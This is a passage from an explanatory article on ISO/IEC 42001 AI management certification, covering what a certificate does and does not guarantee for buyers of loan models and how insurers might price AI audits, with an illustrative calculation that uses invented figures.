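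The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. BSI, which sells certification, lists the standard's requirements in its *AI governance and assurance webinar* (2026), including risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and an annex of 38 controls on matters such as data and suppliers. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio or maximum error rate, so a loan model from a certified seller could still be unfair.

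The certificate of Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, covers its use of AI to support software development, in consulting and in its internal processes, and states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products". It refers to a Statement of Applicability, the document in which a company lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the rest. A buyer should ask for that document as well. The certifying body decided to certify the company in April 2026 and has until April 2027 to make its first follow-up visit. ISACA's *The EU AI Act has teeth. Now comes the hard part* warns that a system audited six months ago may not be the one running today, and a year leaves time for even more change.

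Buyers should also check who issued the certificate. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) advertises that Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body, has accredited the company to certify under the standard. Accreditation is worth having because it means someone has checked the certifier. A lender buying a loan model should also ask for results on applicants like its own, and for the right to run its own tests after an update.

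### Insurers

The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that insurers and large customers could push AI developers towards outside audits even if governments don't. Insurers have a motive because they pay when things go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that many existing liability policies neither exclude AI risks nor explicitly cover them, so insurers may already cover risks they never priced. Some insurers are responding with exclusions, lower limits or special AI policies.

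To offer a discount for an audit, an insurer has to know how much the audit reduces expected losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of lenders with unaudited loan models face a claim each year, compared with 1% of lenders with audited ones, and that the average claim costs $2 million. The expected loss per lender is then $40,000 a year without an audit and $20,000 with one, so the insurer could take up to $20,000 off the annual premium. If the audit costs $50,000, the discount alone won't persuade a lender to buy it.

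Those percentages are hard to verify. The insurer would need about 2,300 lenders of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size in one year's records. It could pool several years of records or share data with competitors, but only if the audits are comparable. It can't learn what either kind of audit achieves from records that mix firms whose auditor retrained the model with firms whose auditor read the policy documents. The need for comparable audits is the strongest practical argument for the kind of common standards Manheim and colleagues want.

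Careful lenders may also be more likely to choose audits, in which case their low claims would partly reflect their care rather than the audit. An insurer can still treat a voluntary audit as a sign of a good customer, but the sign will lose much of its value if the insurer makes audits compulsory, because careless lenders will have them too. The insurer also has to worry about many lenders using the same vendor's model, because one fault could produce hundreds of claims at once, and separate audits of each lender might all miss it.

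Van Bruwaene has no known published view on any of this. His company's records of tests and approvals could be useful to an insurer investigating a claim. To price the risk beforehand, an insurer would need loss records from many firms, including firms that never bought the company's software.
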